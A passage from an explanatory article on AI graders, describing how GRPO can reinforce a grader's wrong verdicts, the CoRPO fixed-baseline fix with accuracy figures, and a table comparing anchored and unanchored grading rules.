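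The training method had a similar flaw. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one example from Garg and colleagues, the grader picked the wrong solution and received a reward of −1. The group's average was −1.125, so GRPO would have reinforced the mistake. In one early batch, 18% of attempts were failures that GRPO reinforced.

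CoRPO replaces the average with

baseline = max(minimum reward for a correct choice, group average).

With the minimum set at 0, the mistaken attempt falls short by 1, so training discourages it. Once most attempts are correct, the average rises above 0 and attempts are again judged against one another. Accuracy changed little. After training on coding, the CoRPO grader was right on 61.7% of maths pairs, compared with 60.2% for GRPO, but it did slightly worse on coding (65.5% against 67.1%).

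A grader can use a known answer to the same question as the fixed point, or anchor. The table extends the earlier calculation, with d = 1, to a grader that compares each new answer with one or two anchors.

| Rule for passing | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient verdict, no anchor | 99% | 90% | 54% |
| Looks better than a known wrong answer | 76% | 50% | 63% |
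| Looks better than a known correct answer | 50% | 24% | 63% |
| Looks better than the midpoint between the two | 66% | 34% | 66% |
| Verdict with the best cut-off, no anchor | 69% | 31% | 69% |

Comparing a new answer with any anchor cancels out the grader's leniency, which applies equally to both. No anchor reaches the 76% for a mixed pair, because the new answer may be correct or wrong whatever the anchor is. A single anchor also adds noise, since it may look unusually good or bad. Averaging over several anchors would bring the result closer to 69%.

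The table covers only graders that go by general impressions. A grader told which anchor is correct can do much better by checking whether the new answer reaches the same figures. This is why Phi-4, which was guessing on pairs it couldn't solve, reached a kappa of 0.75 with the human reference. Asking the grader only which answer is better isn't enough. A lease answer that charges ten months is better than the invented one, which charges twelve, and worse than the accountants' solution, which charges nine. An equally correct answer in different words might lose to the accountants' solution on style. A pass mark requires asking the grader whether the new answer agrees with the correct one on the expense and the accrual.
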